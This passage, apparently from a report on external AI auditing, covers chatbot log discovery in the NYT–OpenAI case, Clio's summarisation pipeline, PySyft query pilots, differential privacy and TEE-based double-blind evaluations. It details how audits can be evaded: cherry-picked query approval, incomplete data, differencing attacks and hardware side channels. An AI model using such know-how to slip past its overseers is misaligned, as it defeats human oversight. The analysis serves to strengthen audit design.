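The publishers also complain that the sample was not the one they had chosen. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They say this amounts to 10% of the sample, although the figures they list add up to closer to 9%.

Replacing the missing conversations would bias the result only if they differed from the rest. A million typical conversations would contain only 10 to 60 relevant ones, and their replacements would contain about as many. The publishers say the missing conversations did differ, and that the final sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT answered a question using material it fetched from the web, including their articles. To settle this, an auditor would need to know which records disappeared and why, and ideally have some details about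 them from before the deletion.

The more serious allegation is that the publishers accepted a small sample because OpenAI misstated what was technically possible. OpenAI had told the court that it had no ready means of searching its stored conversations for the publishers' articles, a claim the publishers couldn't check from outside. The News Plaintiffs say a company witness contradicted this in April 2026, and that by June 2023 OpenAI had already assembled 78 million de-identified conversations for its own tests. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the company told the court in August that it had neither misrepresented its ability to search nor violated an order to preserve logs.

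Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that by then Wang had already ordered OpenAI, in March, to hand over another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. These logs could show how the model behaved without the filter. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the two sides were to discuss privacy protections for the logs in a confidential conference. Outsiders therefore can't judge how strong those protections are.

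*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in early November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide some or all of the case without a trial. The logs have therefore not yet led to a public finding about how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles. Getting them took more than a year of argument in a federal court that could punish refusal, and an auditor working under a voluntary agreement would have neither that power nor that much time.

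### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's Clio is an example of the second approach. It uses AI models to find patterns across millions of conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, so that human reviewers don't have to read them (Tamkin et al., 2024). Tamkin and colleagues compare it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. The process has five steps, and the vet's conversation would pass through them roughly as follows.

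1. **Extraction.** A model reads each conversation and writes down a few attributes, called facets. One facet is what the user asked for. The model has instructions to leave out personal details, so the vet's request might become "help writing to an insurer after a fire".
2. **Clustering.** Software groups conversations whose facets are similar. The vet's request would probably join many others about insurance claims.
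3. **Summary and size filter.** Each cluster gets a short description, and the system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few users.
4. **Privacy check.** Another model grades each description from 1 to 5. A 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names or locations, and a 5 means that it contains only general details.
5. **Hierarchy.** The system arranges the remaining clusters under broader headings, which makes them easier to browse.

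*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from summaries like these, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. The size filter probably protects the vet more than any other step, because a description based on at least 50 people's conversations is unlikely to be about her alone.

Still, these steps provide no mathematical guarantee of privacy. The first and fourth depend on models following instructions, and the grading model receives only the description. It might accept "vets on small islands dealing with insurers" as general even if there are very few such vets. The size filter can also fail if one person, or several people working together, supplied most of the conversations in a cluster. A cluster of 50 conversations then gives much less privacy than one with 50 separate users, which is a reason to count users as well as conversations.

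Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude. Tamkin and colleagues report the most common uses on the company's free and Pro plans, and how use differs between people who write in different languages. Clio suits these questions because they are about large groups, and it discards small ones. An auditor usually wants to know something else, such as whether the model ever gave serious help to someone planning an attack.

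### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use

OpenAI used a stricter rule for its own research. *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Aaron Chatterji and colleagues published in September 2025, drew on a million de-identified messages. OpenAI told the court that nobody on the research team was allowed to read the messages, and that the company always removes identifiers before analysing the content of conversations. The analysis therefore had to be automated.

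This protects users from curious researchers, but it also keeps the researchers from noticing when the software misclassifies a message. Suppose a classifier can choose between "health", "writing" and "other". The vet's conversation could reasonably go under any of them, and the resulting table would not show that the choice was unclear. If nobody may read the messages from the study, someone has to check the classifier on other conversations, such as invented ones or those that users have agreed to share.

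OpenAI cited this study to explain why it had de-identified all 20 million conversations in the lawsuit. Wang had suggested that de-identifying them all made sense only if the company planned to hand them all over. OpenAI's explanation is plausible. The episode shows that the company can analyse conversations on a large scale without letting people read them, which is what an auditor would want if she could trust the process.

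### What an auditor would have to test

In both systems the company chooses the conversations, the software and the instructions, and decides what to publish. A favourable summary could mean that the model behaved well, but it could also result from a faulty pipeline or from the company's selection of conversations or findings. An auditor would have to rule out those last two explanations before relying on the summary.

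| What could go wrong | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|
| The company leaves out some products, dates or groups of users | Compare the number of conversations processed with billing records and server totals, broken down by product and week |
| The model misdescribes conversations when it extracts their facets | Have a cleared reader compare a random sample of conversations with the extracted facets |
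| The clustering buries a harmful topic in a harmless one | Add invented conversations on a known topic, in known numbers, and see where they end up |
| The company changes the instructions or drops awkward clusters | Agree the software, instructions and minimum sizes in advance, and keep a count of what each step removes |
| The summaries reveal someone's identity | Add invented people with distinctive details, and ask an independent team to find them in the output |

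The second test need not expose many users. If a cleared reader checks 400 randomly chosen conversations and finds that the model misdescribed 20, the error rate is about 5%, plus or minus two percentage points. But this average could hide the most important errors. A model might describe recipes perfectly and still summarise a veiled request for help poisoning someone as "questions about household chemicals". The reader should therefore check separate samples of conversations on sensitive subjects, even though users would least like a stranger to read those.

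Real users describe the same harmful aim in different words, in different languages and over several sessions, so the auditor's invented conversations should too. If the auditor writes 200 nearly identical requests, the software will group them easily and look better than it is. The company should not know which conversations are invented.

### What minimum group sizes hide

Even an honest and accurate pipeline would miss rare harms, because the size filter is designed to remove small clusters. Suppose a company runs a Clio-like system on a random million conversations and discards clusters smaller than 50. To appear in the report, a pattern would have to make up about 0.005% of all conversations, which is 25,000 on a service with 500 million. A pattern that occurred 10,000 times would typically contribute about 20 conversations to the sample and be left out.

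The behaviour in the copyright case might well disappear too. At the publishers' estimated rate, a million conversations would contain 10 to 60 relevant ones. Even 60 might not form a cluster, because the software groups conversations by a facet such as the user's request, not by whether the answer copied an article. They would be scattered across clusters about topics such as politics, sport and cooking.

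Similar requests can also end up in different clusters. If the system splits 120 conversations about stalking a former partner into three clusters of 40, it discards all three, although it would have kept a single cluster of 120. With a minimum number of users, even 3,000 conversations in which one person planned a violent attack would never appear as a separate cluster, because the rule exists to suppress clusters with only one user.

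Processing every conversation instead of a sample would help reveal patterns spread across many users, because clusters would grow while the minimum cluster size stayed at 50, but it would not reveal a lone attacker. Lowering the minimum would catch more cases but make each description more likely to point to a particular person.

An auditor could ask how many conversations the filter discarded. If she learned that it was 4%, for example, she would know how much of the record the summaries leave out, but not whether any of it was harmful. The company could also run a classifier for a few agreed harms over every conversation before any clustering, and report only the totals. That would catch stalking requests however they were scattered, as long as stalking was one of the agreed harms.

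To find harms that nobody had thought to list, someone would have to look at the discarded clusters. A cleared reader could do this on the company's premises, starting with the descriptions and opening a conversation only when its description was concerning. She would see far fewer private conversations than the plaintiffs' experts received in the ChatGPT case. But those conversations would be among the easiest to trace to a particular person, because the system discarded them when too few others resembled them.

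## Questions run on the company's own servers: the LinkedIn and Dailymotion pilots

Anthropic decides what Clio looks for, and outsiders see only the results it publishes. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, built PySyft, an open-source library that lets outsiders ask their own questions about a company's records. PySyft runs the outsider's analysis on the company's servers and sends back only the answer. In 2023 four researchers used it to study how LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion recommend content. Neither company is a frontier AI developer, but a log of what a recommendation system showed people is about as sensitive, and as hard for outsiders to get, as a log of what a chatbot told them.

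### How PySyft works

OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* demonstrates the procedure on a log of responses from GPT-2, an early language model. The procedure would work much the same way on a log of flagged accounts.

The company sets up a server and loads the real log along with mock data, which has the same columns but invented values. The auditor can download only the mock data. Suppose she wants to know how many flagged accounts went unreviewed for more than 24 hours. She writes a short program that compares the time of each flag with the time of its review and counts the late ones. She then runs it on the mock data to check that it works, although the resulting number is meaningless.

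The auditor then submits the program as a request. An employee of the company reads the code, tests it on the mock data, and approves it, refuses it or asks for changes. A program that copied out email addresses should fail this review. If the company approves the program, it runs on the real log and the auditor downloads the count. She never holds the records, so she can't lose or leak them.

With PySyft, an auditor can propose any analysis she can write in the programming language Python. If a company offered a fixed menu of questions instead, its engineers would have to extend the menu whenever an auditor thought of a new one.

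### What the pilots found

The pilots grew out of the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies to act against terrorist content online. It was a response to a live-streamed terrorist attack that killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. According to the UK government's *OpenMined*, a case study told from OpenMined's point of view, the research initiative was announced in September 2022 and its first phase ended on November 11, 2023. That period of about fourteen months included building the software, so it doesn't show how long an auditor would wait for the answer to one question.

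LinkedIn and Dailymotion supplied different data and controlled the researchers' queries in different ways. Most of the details come from *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025), OpenMined's own account of the technology. The description of LinkedIn's data comes from OpenDP, the project whose privacy software LinkedIn required the researchers to use.

| | LinkedIn | Dailymotion |
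|---|---|---|
| Data | About 70 million rows, each for the top-ranked post in a user's feed in one session | 10 million recommendation records, with the company's "suggestiveness" scores for the videos |
| Questions | Does viewing differ by industry? Does the choice of algorithm affect which job adverts people see? | Do three algorithms promote suggestive videos at different rates? How evenly do they spread recommendations? |
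| Control over queries | A limit on differential privacy's parameter for each request, set by LinkedIn's data managers | Manual approval of every query by the data governance team |
| Main findings | Technology, finance and law had two to three times their share of US employment | The main algorithm recommended videos with scores across the whole range; the other two kept to scores below 0.5 |

The LinkedIn result doesn't show a bias in the algorithm, although Wagh and colleagues present it as evidence that the method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases". Lawyers and software engineers probably use LinkedIn more than builders do, so their industries would be over-represented even if LinkedIn showed posts in random order. To isolate the algorithm's effect, the researchers would need to compare the posts it showed with all the posts it could have shown.

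The pilots compared algorithms on how evenly they spread attention, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item gets an equal share and approaches 1 if one item gets everything. LinkedIn's AI-based ranking scored 0.31 and its traditional ranking 0.28, each plus or minus 0.02, so the difference may be little more than chance. Dailymotion's main algorithm scored 0.68, and the top 10% of videos received 75% of its recommendations. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* concludes that LinkedIn distributes content more evenly. That may be true, but top-ranked posts and recommended videos differ enough to make the comparison rough.

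The Dailymotion study came closer to the concerns behind the Christchurch Call. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the researchers found the company's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. But the study relied on Dailymotion's own suggestiveness score, which combined signals of violence and sexual content. A calm recruitment video for a terrorist group might score low, and the analysis would then count it as harmless.

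Accounts differ on how the pilots protected privacy. The UK government's case study implies that differential privacy, with an automatically enforced limit, covered the queries at both companies. Wagh and colleagues say that Dailymotion relied on access control and manual approval instead, although they also describe the Gini calculation as differentially private. Their account is more specific and probably more accurate. OpenMined's wider toolkit includes cryptographic methods for combining data from several parties who don't trust each other, but each pilot produced its results on a single server and didn't use these methods.

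LinkedIn's mock data also caused trouble because it was smaller and tidier than the real data, which had many extreme values. Code that worked on the mock data ran into unforeseen problems on the real data, and the researchers had to make further requests to learn what the real data looked like. Wagh and colleagues still think the study would have been impossible without mock data.

Most of what is public about the pilots comes from OpenMined, and Wagh and colleagues list all four people who wrote the initiative's 2024 technical report as OpenMined staff. OpenMined also reports that Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, pledged $500,000 to the research. There is no sign that this money influenced the findings, but the pilots are better evidence that the software works than that it can catch a company hiding something.

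### A search of training data

A second demonstration is closer to frontier AI. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hosted a private collection of training data for a language model, and an evaluator used PySyft to search it for dangerous biological knowledge. The evaluator searched for the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) as stand-ins for more dangerous pathogens. The collection held more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, plus a non-public set from the UK AI Safety Institute with a lot of material on these organisms. OpenMined published the code in October 2024.

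The search method gave a document a high score if the document used a search term often and most others did not. For "subtilis", it found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of what it returned was relevant. The corresponding figures were 57% and 21% for "influenza", and 60% and 11% for "RSV". EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary to the evaluator.

The project could calculate these error rates only because it already knew which documents were relevant. An auditor searching a real company's training data wouldn't know this. If her search for a customer's confidential text returned nothing, the text might be absent or her method might have missed it, and she couldn't open the documents to check. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well their method performs before they run it remotely. The company could also release a small sample of documents for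 the evaluator to read, though this would sacrifice some privacy.

### How two harmless counts expose one person

Returning only counts does not fully protect users, even if the company refuses to report small ones, because an outsider can combine two large counts to learn about a single person.

If hospital staff use an AI assistant and the developer's log shows each user's job, an auditor could learn about one person from counts alone, even if the developer releases only counts of 50 or more. She asks how many staff accounts at one hospital the classifier flagged for suicidal thoughts, and gets 61. She then asks for the same count without anaesthetists, and gets 60. If the hospital has only one anaesthetist, she now knows that the classifier flagged that person. If both answers had been 61, she would have known that the classifier had not flagged the anaesthetist.

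This is a differencing attack. Each query would look harmless to an employee who reviewed it alone. The attack could also happen without anyone intending harm, if two auditors each published one of the counts and a reader subtracted one from the other.

LinkedIn's engineers had already dealt with this problem in a marketing product. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that reports which content LinkedIn members engage with. Its example of an attack uses two queries, one about chief executives in India and another about chief executives in India or at LinkedIn. The second group may contain just one more person, LinkedIn's chief executive.

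Minimum counts have another weakness, which Kenthapadi (2018) described in a talk about privacy at LinkedIn. If the system reports clicks on an advert only when there are at least ten, an attacker can create nine fake profiles, aim the advert at them and one real person, and click on it from all nine. If the system then reports a count, the attacker knows that the real person clicked too. Rounding the counts doesn't fully solve this, because an attacker can watch for a change in the rounded total.

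### What differential privacy costs

The random noise of differential privacy blocks these attacks by limiting how much each answer can depend on any one person. If *D* and *D′* are two versions of the data that differ only in whether they include one person's account, a program *M* is differentially private with parameter ε when, for every set *S* of possible answers,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*).

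A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.5, adding or removing one account can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular account was counted could raise that estimate to at most about 62% after seeing the answer.

For a simple count of accounts, the usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away on both sides. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 2.8 when ε is 0.5. In the hospital example, the difference between two noisy counts would have a standard deviation of 4, so nobody could reliably tell a true difference of one from zero.

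This noise would barely affect a large count. If 1,200 flagged accounts went unreviewed, the reported number would fall between about 1,194 and 1,206 in 95% of cases, and an auditor could confidently say that the company had a serious backlog. But if three accounts went unreviewed, the reported number would be off by three or more about 22% of the time, and it would be zero or negative about one time in nine. The auditor therefore could not rely on it to learn whether a few users planning attacks had gone unreviewed, which is what matters most.

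Repeating the query would reveal more. If the auditor averaged twenty answers to the same question, the noise would shrink to a standard deviation of about 0.6. Each additional answer therefore weakens the privacy guarantee. Under simple composition, a worst-case rule, the values of ε add up, so twenty queries at 0.5 total 10. The factor of 1.65 then becomes e^10, or about 22,000, and the guarantee no longer rules out near-certainty about a person. Actual leakage may be much lower, and more careful accounting can sometimes prove a smaller total, but differential privacy with ε = 10 guarantees little protection by itself.

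To prevent this, a company can set a privacy budget, a limit on the total. With a budget of 1 for twenty counts, each gets 0.05, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 28, which is tolerable for a group of 1,200 accounts but too large for a group of 30. Counts of groups that don't overlap use less of the budget. If every account belongs to only one country, counting the accounts in each of twenty countries at 0.5 per count uses only 0.5 in total, because each account affects only one count.

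Poor mock data reduces the number of useful results an auditor can get from a limited budget. If she needs five attempts on the real data to get her program right, and sees a noisy answer each time, she has used five queries' worth of budget to get one useful result.

She also needs to know whether the noise protects a person or only a row in the log. Each row in LinkedIn's data covered one session, so someone who opened the site 40 times could appear in 40 rows. Noise that hides any single row with ε = 0.5 could guarantee that person only ε = 20. To protect people properly, the company has to limit how many rows each person contributes or add more noise. Rogers and colleagues say their marketing system protects users as well as individual rows.

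### What the company still controls

This arrangement protects users from the auditor, but it is much weaker at preventing the company from misleading the auditor.

Beers and Toner acknowledge that in OpenMined's deployments up to the time of writing, the system's owner had the right to approve or deny every question. In OpenMined's tutorial, the owner runs the program on the real log and sees the result before accepting the request, and EleutherAI also checked the results before releasing them. A company that sees the results first could approve questions with flattering answers and reject the others. It could also effectively refuse a question by setting a tiny privacy budget, which makes the answer very noisy. With ε = 0.01, the noise in a single count has a standard deviation of about 141.

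The UK government's case study claims that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. That may be right for many questions, but the two companies in the pilots had volunteered. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Written evidence* (2023) urges caution about using privacy-enhancing technologies to give approved researchers access to data. It quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that powerful companies should not use data protection to escape accountability.

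Beers and Toner propose a legal remedy for refusals. They point to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that would require social media companies to provide internal information for research projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. A contract could partly address the problem by listing acceptable grounds for refusal, setting a deadline for each decision and letting the auditor publish the requests the company refused. PySyft can also approve requests automatically, which would stop an employee from blocking an awkward answer, but only if the company has agreed to the rules beforehand and can't override them.

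The company can also load incomplete or false data. OpenMined describes five versions of the system in its tutorial and says that in the simplest one, the auditor must trust the company to supply genuine records. Beers and Toner say that the Christchurch pilots used this version. EleutherAI also leaves for future work the problem of proving that an evaluation ran as specified on the promised data.

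OpenMined's reply to this problem is mostly technical. The more advanced versions would add checks, including sealed hardware that can prove which program ran. Beers and Toner also mention possible future safeguards against deleting logs before an audit. These tools could show that nobody altered the data after it was loaded, but not that the company had loaded everything. Legal penalties for supplying false records would help if someone could detect them.

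Noise can make a small falsehood hard to prove. Suppose the company reports two unreviewed accounts with ε = 0.5, and an investigator later finds that there were eight. Correctly generated noise would produce a count of two or lower about one time in 40, so the report is suspicious, but the company could plausibly blame chance. Software that generates the noise outside the company's control, or keeps a protected record of it, would show whether noise explains the low count.

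Finally, the company learns what the auditor suspects. Anyone who reads a program that matches banned users' payment cards against new accounts can tell what it is for. The company could close the matching accounts before the program runs, which would be good for public safety but would hide how long they had been open. To prevent this, the company could commit to a fixed copy of the log before it sees any questions, for example by giving the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Any later change to the file would change the fingerprint.

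OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* says that the organisation is developing features to keep researchers' code private. This conflicts with the review that protects users, because an employee who can't read the program can't tell whether it counts banned users or copies out their names. The company would have to rely on automatic limits on what leaves the server, such as a privacy budget, and on a contract that makes the auditor liable for misuse. The automatic limits would most hamper auditors investigating a handful of serious cases, because the noise added to hide any one user would also hide a single attacker the company had missed.

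## Audits run inside sealed hardware

In the PySyft pilots, the researchers' programs ran on servers that LinkedIn and Dailymotion controlled, so either company could have altered a program or made up its answer. Running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) makes this much harder, because the hardware seals the program off even from the machine's owner. Through remote attestation, the processor can also sign a statement of which program is running, and an outsider can check that statement from anywhere.

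In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had used this kind of hardware to test one of its Gemini models. The hardware kept the model's inner workings hidden from the evaluators and their questions hidden from Google. The test used no user data. A prototype released in July applies the same hardware to users' conversations, but it is not yet fit for a real audit.

### From launch to the release of keys

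*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Gemini test, describes two ways the owner of a computer could cheat the people who use it. The owner could read their data while the computer processes it, or run a different program while pretending to run theirs.

A TEE counters the first by encrypting its memory with a new key, which the chip creates each time the TEE starts and destroys when it stops. Anyone who physically inspected the memory would find only scrambled data. Attestation counters the second. If an auditor and a developer have agreed on a program that counts flagged accounts left unreviewed for more than 24 hours, attestation works roughly as follows.

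1. **Launch.** The company or a cloud provider starts the TEE with the agreed software, which includes an operating system as well as the counting program. The TEE generates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data for this TEE, but only the private key, which stays inside, can decrypt it.
2. **Measurement.** Before each layer of software starts, the layer below it computes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint.
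3. **Signature.** The chip puts the fingerprints and the TEE's public key into a report, along with a random number that the auditor has just supplied. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into it. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old report.
4. **Comparison.** The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates. She then compares the fingerprints with those of the software she agreed to.
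5. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, the company encrypts the key to its case log so that only this TEE can use it. The program decrypts the log, counts the late cases, releases the number and shuts down.

The fourth step helps only if the auditor knows which software a fingerprint stands for. She can find out by building the software from its published source code, provided every build of the same code comes out identical, or she can rely on someone else who has done so. If the company has substituted other software, even one honest person can expose the substitution by publishing a different fingerprint.

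The software must also be secure once it is running. If the operating system accepted remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed its report. Operators therefore use a stripped-down system with no remote login, keyboard or screen, and they restrict the messages that programs can send out.

Auditors have to place some trust in the manufacturer, because it vouches for the chip's keys and keeps the lowest layers of software closed. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the manufacturer to break the guarantees. That is true only if the hardware has no exploitable flaws. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites published attacks that extract secrets through side effects of the computation, interrupt the protected software or make the processor misidentify where data sits in memory. Since the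 signed report also shows which versions of the software are running, an auditor can refuse to use a TEE with a known flaw, but this doesn't protect her against flaws that nobody has disclosed.

### What a signed report proves

If the hardware is sound, the auditor knows that the agreed program produced the number. The program can also include a fingerprint of the log in its output, so she knows which file it read. The PySyft pilots did not provide either assurance.

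However, attestation does not prove that the program measures the right thing. If it measures only how quickly a company handles cases, a company that dismisses every case immediately will get a perfect score with a genuine signature.

The signature on an audit report doesn't prove that the log is complete. A company that deletes its mishandled cases before encrypting the log will still receive a properly signed report with no failures, so the auditor needs to compare the log with outside records. People may forget this because a chip manufacturer backs the signature.

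Nor does attestation make the output private. If both sides approve a program that prints customers' names, the TEE will print them.

### The 2024 trial and the Gemini test

The Gemini test was designed to protect both the evaluators' questions and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Evaluators want to hide their questions from the developer because a model trained on them, even by accident, can score higher than its abilities justify. Developers want to hide the weights because anyone who copies them can run the model.

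OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with non-sensitive material. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's confidential tests. Anthropic and UK AISI both reviewed and signed the evaluation code, which then ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Microsoft's cloud with an Nvidia H100, a GPU used for large AI models.

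The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial did not solve the problem of hiding the model's architecture. The researcher could see all of it, which a company would want to prevent if the model were its own.

The 2026 test used real confidential material. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit whose staff include Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and AVERI's staff judged the responses.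 Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The AVERI test ran on Google's cloud, in a trusted execution environment (TEE) with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU. Each side submitted its code and had it approved through PySyft. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

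The technical report gives no scores, so the public did not learn how often Gemini gave harmful answers. The test did show that a large developer would load a proprietary model into such a system, and that evaluators would trust the system with unpublished questions. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call the model "frontier class". That label is generous, since Flash Lite was the lightest model in the Gemini 2.5 family and ran on one GPU.

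The protection was also weaker than designed. The design lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. Gemini's code relied on Google's own unpublished functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confine it to the list. Google told AVERI about this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.

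Trask and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps. Outsiders can't rebuild the operating system and get an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys. The test also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report, which made Google part of the verification process as well as the developer under test and the owner of the computers. The argument that a cloud provider would need the manufacturer's help to cheat assumes that users can check the software themselves, but in this test they could only partly do so.

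This setup may well be good enough for the purpose Isaac and colleagues describe, which is mainly to keep test questions out of future training data. It makes an accidental leak much less likely than if AVERI had sent its prompts through Gemini's ordinary interface. The test offers less assurance against a company determined to read the questions. Almost everything public about the test also comes from its participants. About half of the report's authors work at Google, and its first author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations.

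### Connecting the tested model to the one people use

Even a perfectly sealed test doesn't show that the model in the TEE is the one customers get. The evaluators couldn't inspect the weights, and the report on the Gemini test describes no way to check that they matched those of the public product.

In June 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed a way to check that customers get the model that was audited. During the audit, a trusted execution environment (TEE) computes a fingerprint of the model's weights and publishes it in a public log with the score. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in another TEE, which starts only if the weights have the same fingerprint. Each answer comes with a signed statement connecting it to the audited model. This would expose a company that had one model audited and sold another, but only if the company served all its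 customers from TEEs.

The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud, in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that had little memory and worked only with ordinary processors (CPUs). The test therefore used a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. The TEE can prove that the compressed model was made from the full one, but the two may still behave differently, so an auditor should be wary of applying one model's score to the other.

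### What the sealing costs

Schnabl and colleagues also measured the cost of running the model inside and outside a TEE.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| CPU with a TEE | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| CPU without a TEE, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| CPU without a TEE, same hourly price | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| GPU without a TEE | $0.12 | 202 |

Running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) slowed it by only about 10% on the same number of cores, but roughly doubled the price because the TEE needed a larger server. Most of the extra cost came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but by their own prices that is the ratio for a CPU without a TEE. With the TEE, the ratio is about 48.

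These rates would be tolerable for a benchmark of 500 prompts but not for a large archive of conversations. At the prototype's rates, having a model read a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $58,000 and occupy one machine for 17 years. At the GPU's rates, it would cost about $1,200 and take 57 days.

GPUs with built-in encryption have since closed most of this gap. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, put the usual slowdown at 5% to 7%. They work for Tinfoil, which sells this kind of computing, so they have an interest in a low figure. They also report a higher figure from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. When Pour Demain ran an open model with about 744 billion parameters across eight GPUs, using a tool that records the model's internal activity, encryption added 33% to 38% to the running time.

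The difference comes mainly from the encrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Normally the CPU can replay a whole recorded sequence of operations with one instruction. The recording tool doesn't work with these replays, so the CPU has to send the operations one by one, and each trip adds a small delay. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, changes to software and settings can remove most of the slowdown from encryption for ordinary use, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

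Computing costs are therefore no longer a convincing reason to refuse this kind of audit. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now human work, such as negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

### Putting users' records in the TEE

All of these tests protected the developer's weights or the evaluators' questions, but not users, because the evaluators wrote or collected the prompts themselves and used no customer conversations. A TEE can hold a log of conversations as easily as a benchmark. Writing a program to analyze the log is harder. A few lines of code can count late reviews, but judging whether a model helped someone plan a crime requires a program that can interpret the conversation.

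The "auditor in a box", an open-source prototype released in July 2026, runs a language model in a TEE to read private records according to a plan that both sides have signed. The plan lists the inputs, every processing step and the permitted outputs. Each step is either ordinary code, whose exact text both sides sign, or a task for a named open model with written rules it must follow. Both sides must sign any change to the plan. The model is open so that both sides can examine it and test it on their own examples before they sign.

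One proposed use of the auditor in a box is to check the conversations of business customers with zero data retention. A developer that keeps none of their conversations can check messages only as they arrive, so it may miss a harmful request that someone has split into several innocent-looking ones. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing addresses a similar problem. In the auditor in a box proposal, the developer would encrypt each conversation with the TEE's public key and store only the encrypted version, which its own staff can't read. To run a check, it would send the encrypted logs and a question to the TEE, which would decrypt the logs inside and release only the kind of answer that the plan allows.

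The designers acknowledge that this is no longer zero retention. A customer who wanted its conversations deleted would have to accept that copies exist, and a hardware flaw discovered years later could expose them. The customer would also have to trust the developer not to keep a second, readable copy when its model first processes the conversation. The private key works only with the same software on the same chip, so unless the plan provides for a transfer, a broken chip could make the entire archive unreadable, even to the auditor.

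### A worked example: work chats and personal chats

In one of the prototype's examples, a woman uploads a batch of her own chats, and a fictional developer called OpenBrain is allowed to ask only what share are about work and what share are personal. If she uploads 20 chats, the process might go like this.

1. **Scope check.** The TEE compares OpenBrain's question with the signed rules. The permitted question passes. A question about which chats mention her health fails, and the TEE never runs it.
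2. **Classification.** The model reads the chats and labels 14 of them "work" and six "personal".
3. **Output filter.** Ordinary code searches the result for personal details and checks that each group contains at least three chats. A further check compares the result with the policy.
4. **Release.** OpenBrain receives the two counts, 14 and six, and none of the text.

If only two chats had been personal, the TEE would have to withhold either both counts or the total. Otherwise, OpenBrain could find the hidden count by subtracting the other count from the total. Repeating the question after she uploads one more chat would allow a differencing attack, as in the hospital example.

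A minimum group size of three protects very little in this example because all the chats belong to the same person. The minimum makes it harder to tell which of her chats are personal, but OpenBrain still learns how she divides her time. An audit of many users' records should set the minimum in people rather than chats, and set it much higher than three.

The scope check matters because someone could switch a monitoring model from looking for people making biological weapons to looking for people with particular political views by changing the description of its target. The customer normally never sees that description, but in the auditor in a box, the customer signs the rules that limit it. If a language model does the checking, however, it might approve an intrusive question that is innocently worded.

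### How much one bit can reveal

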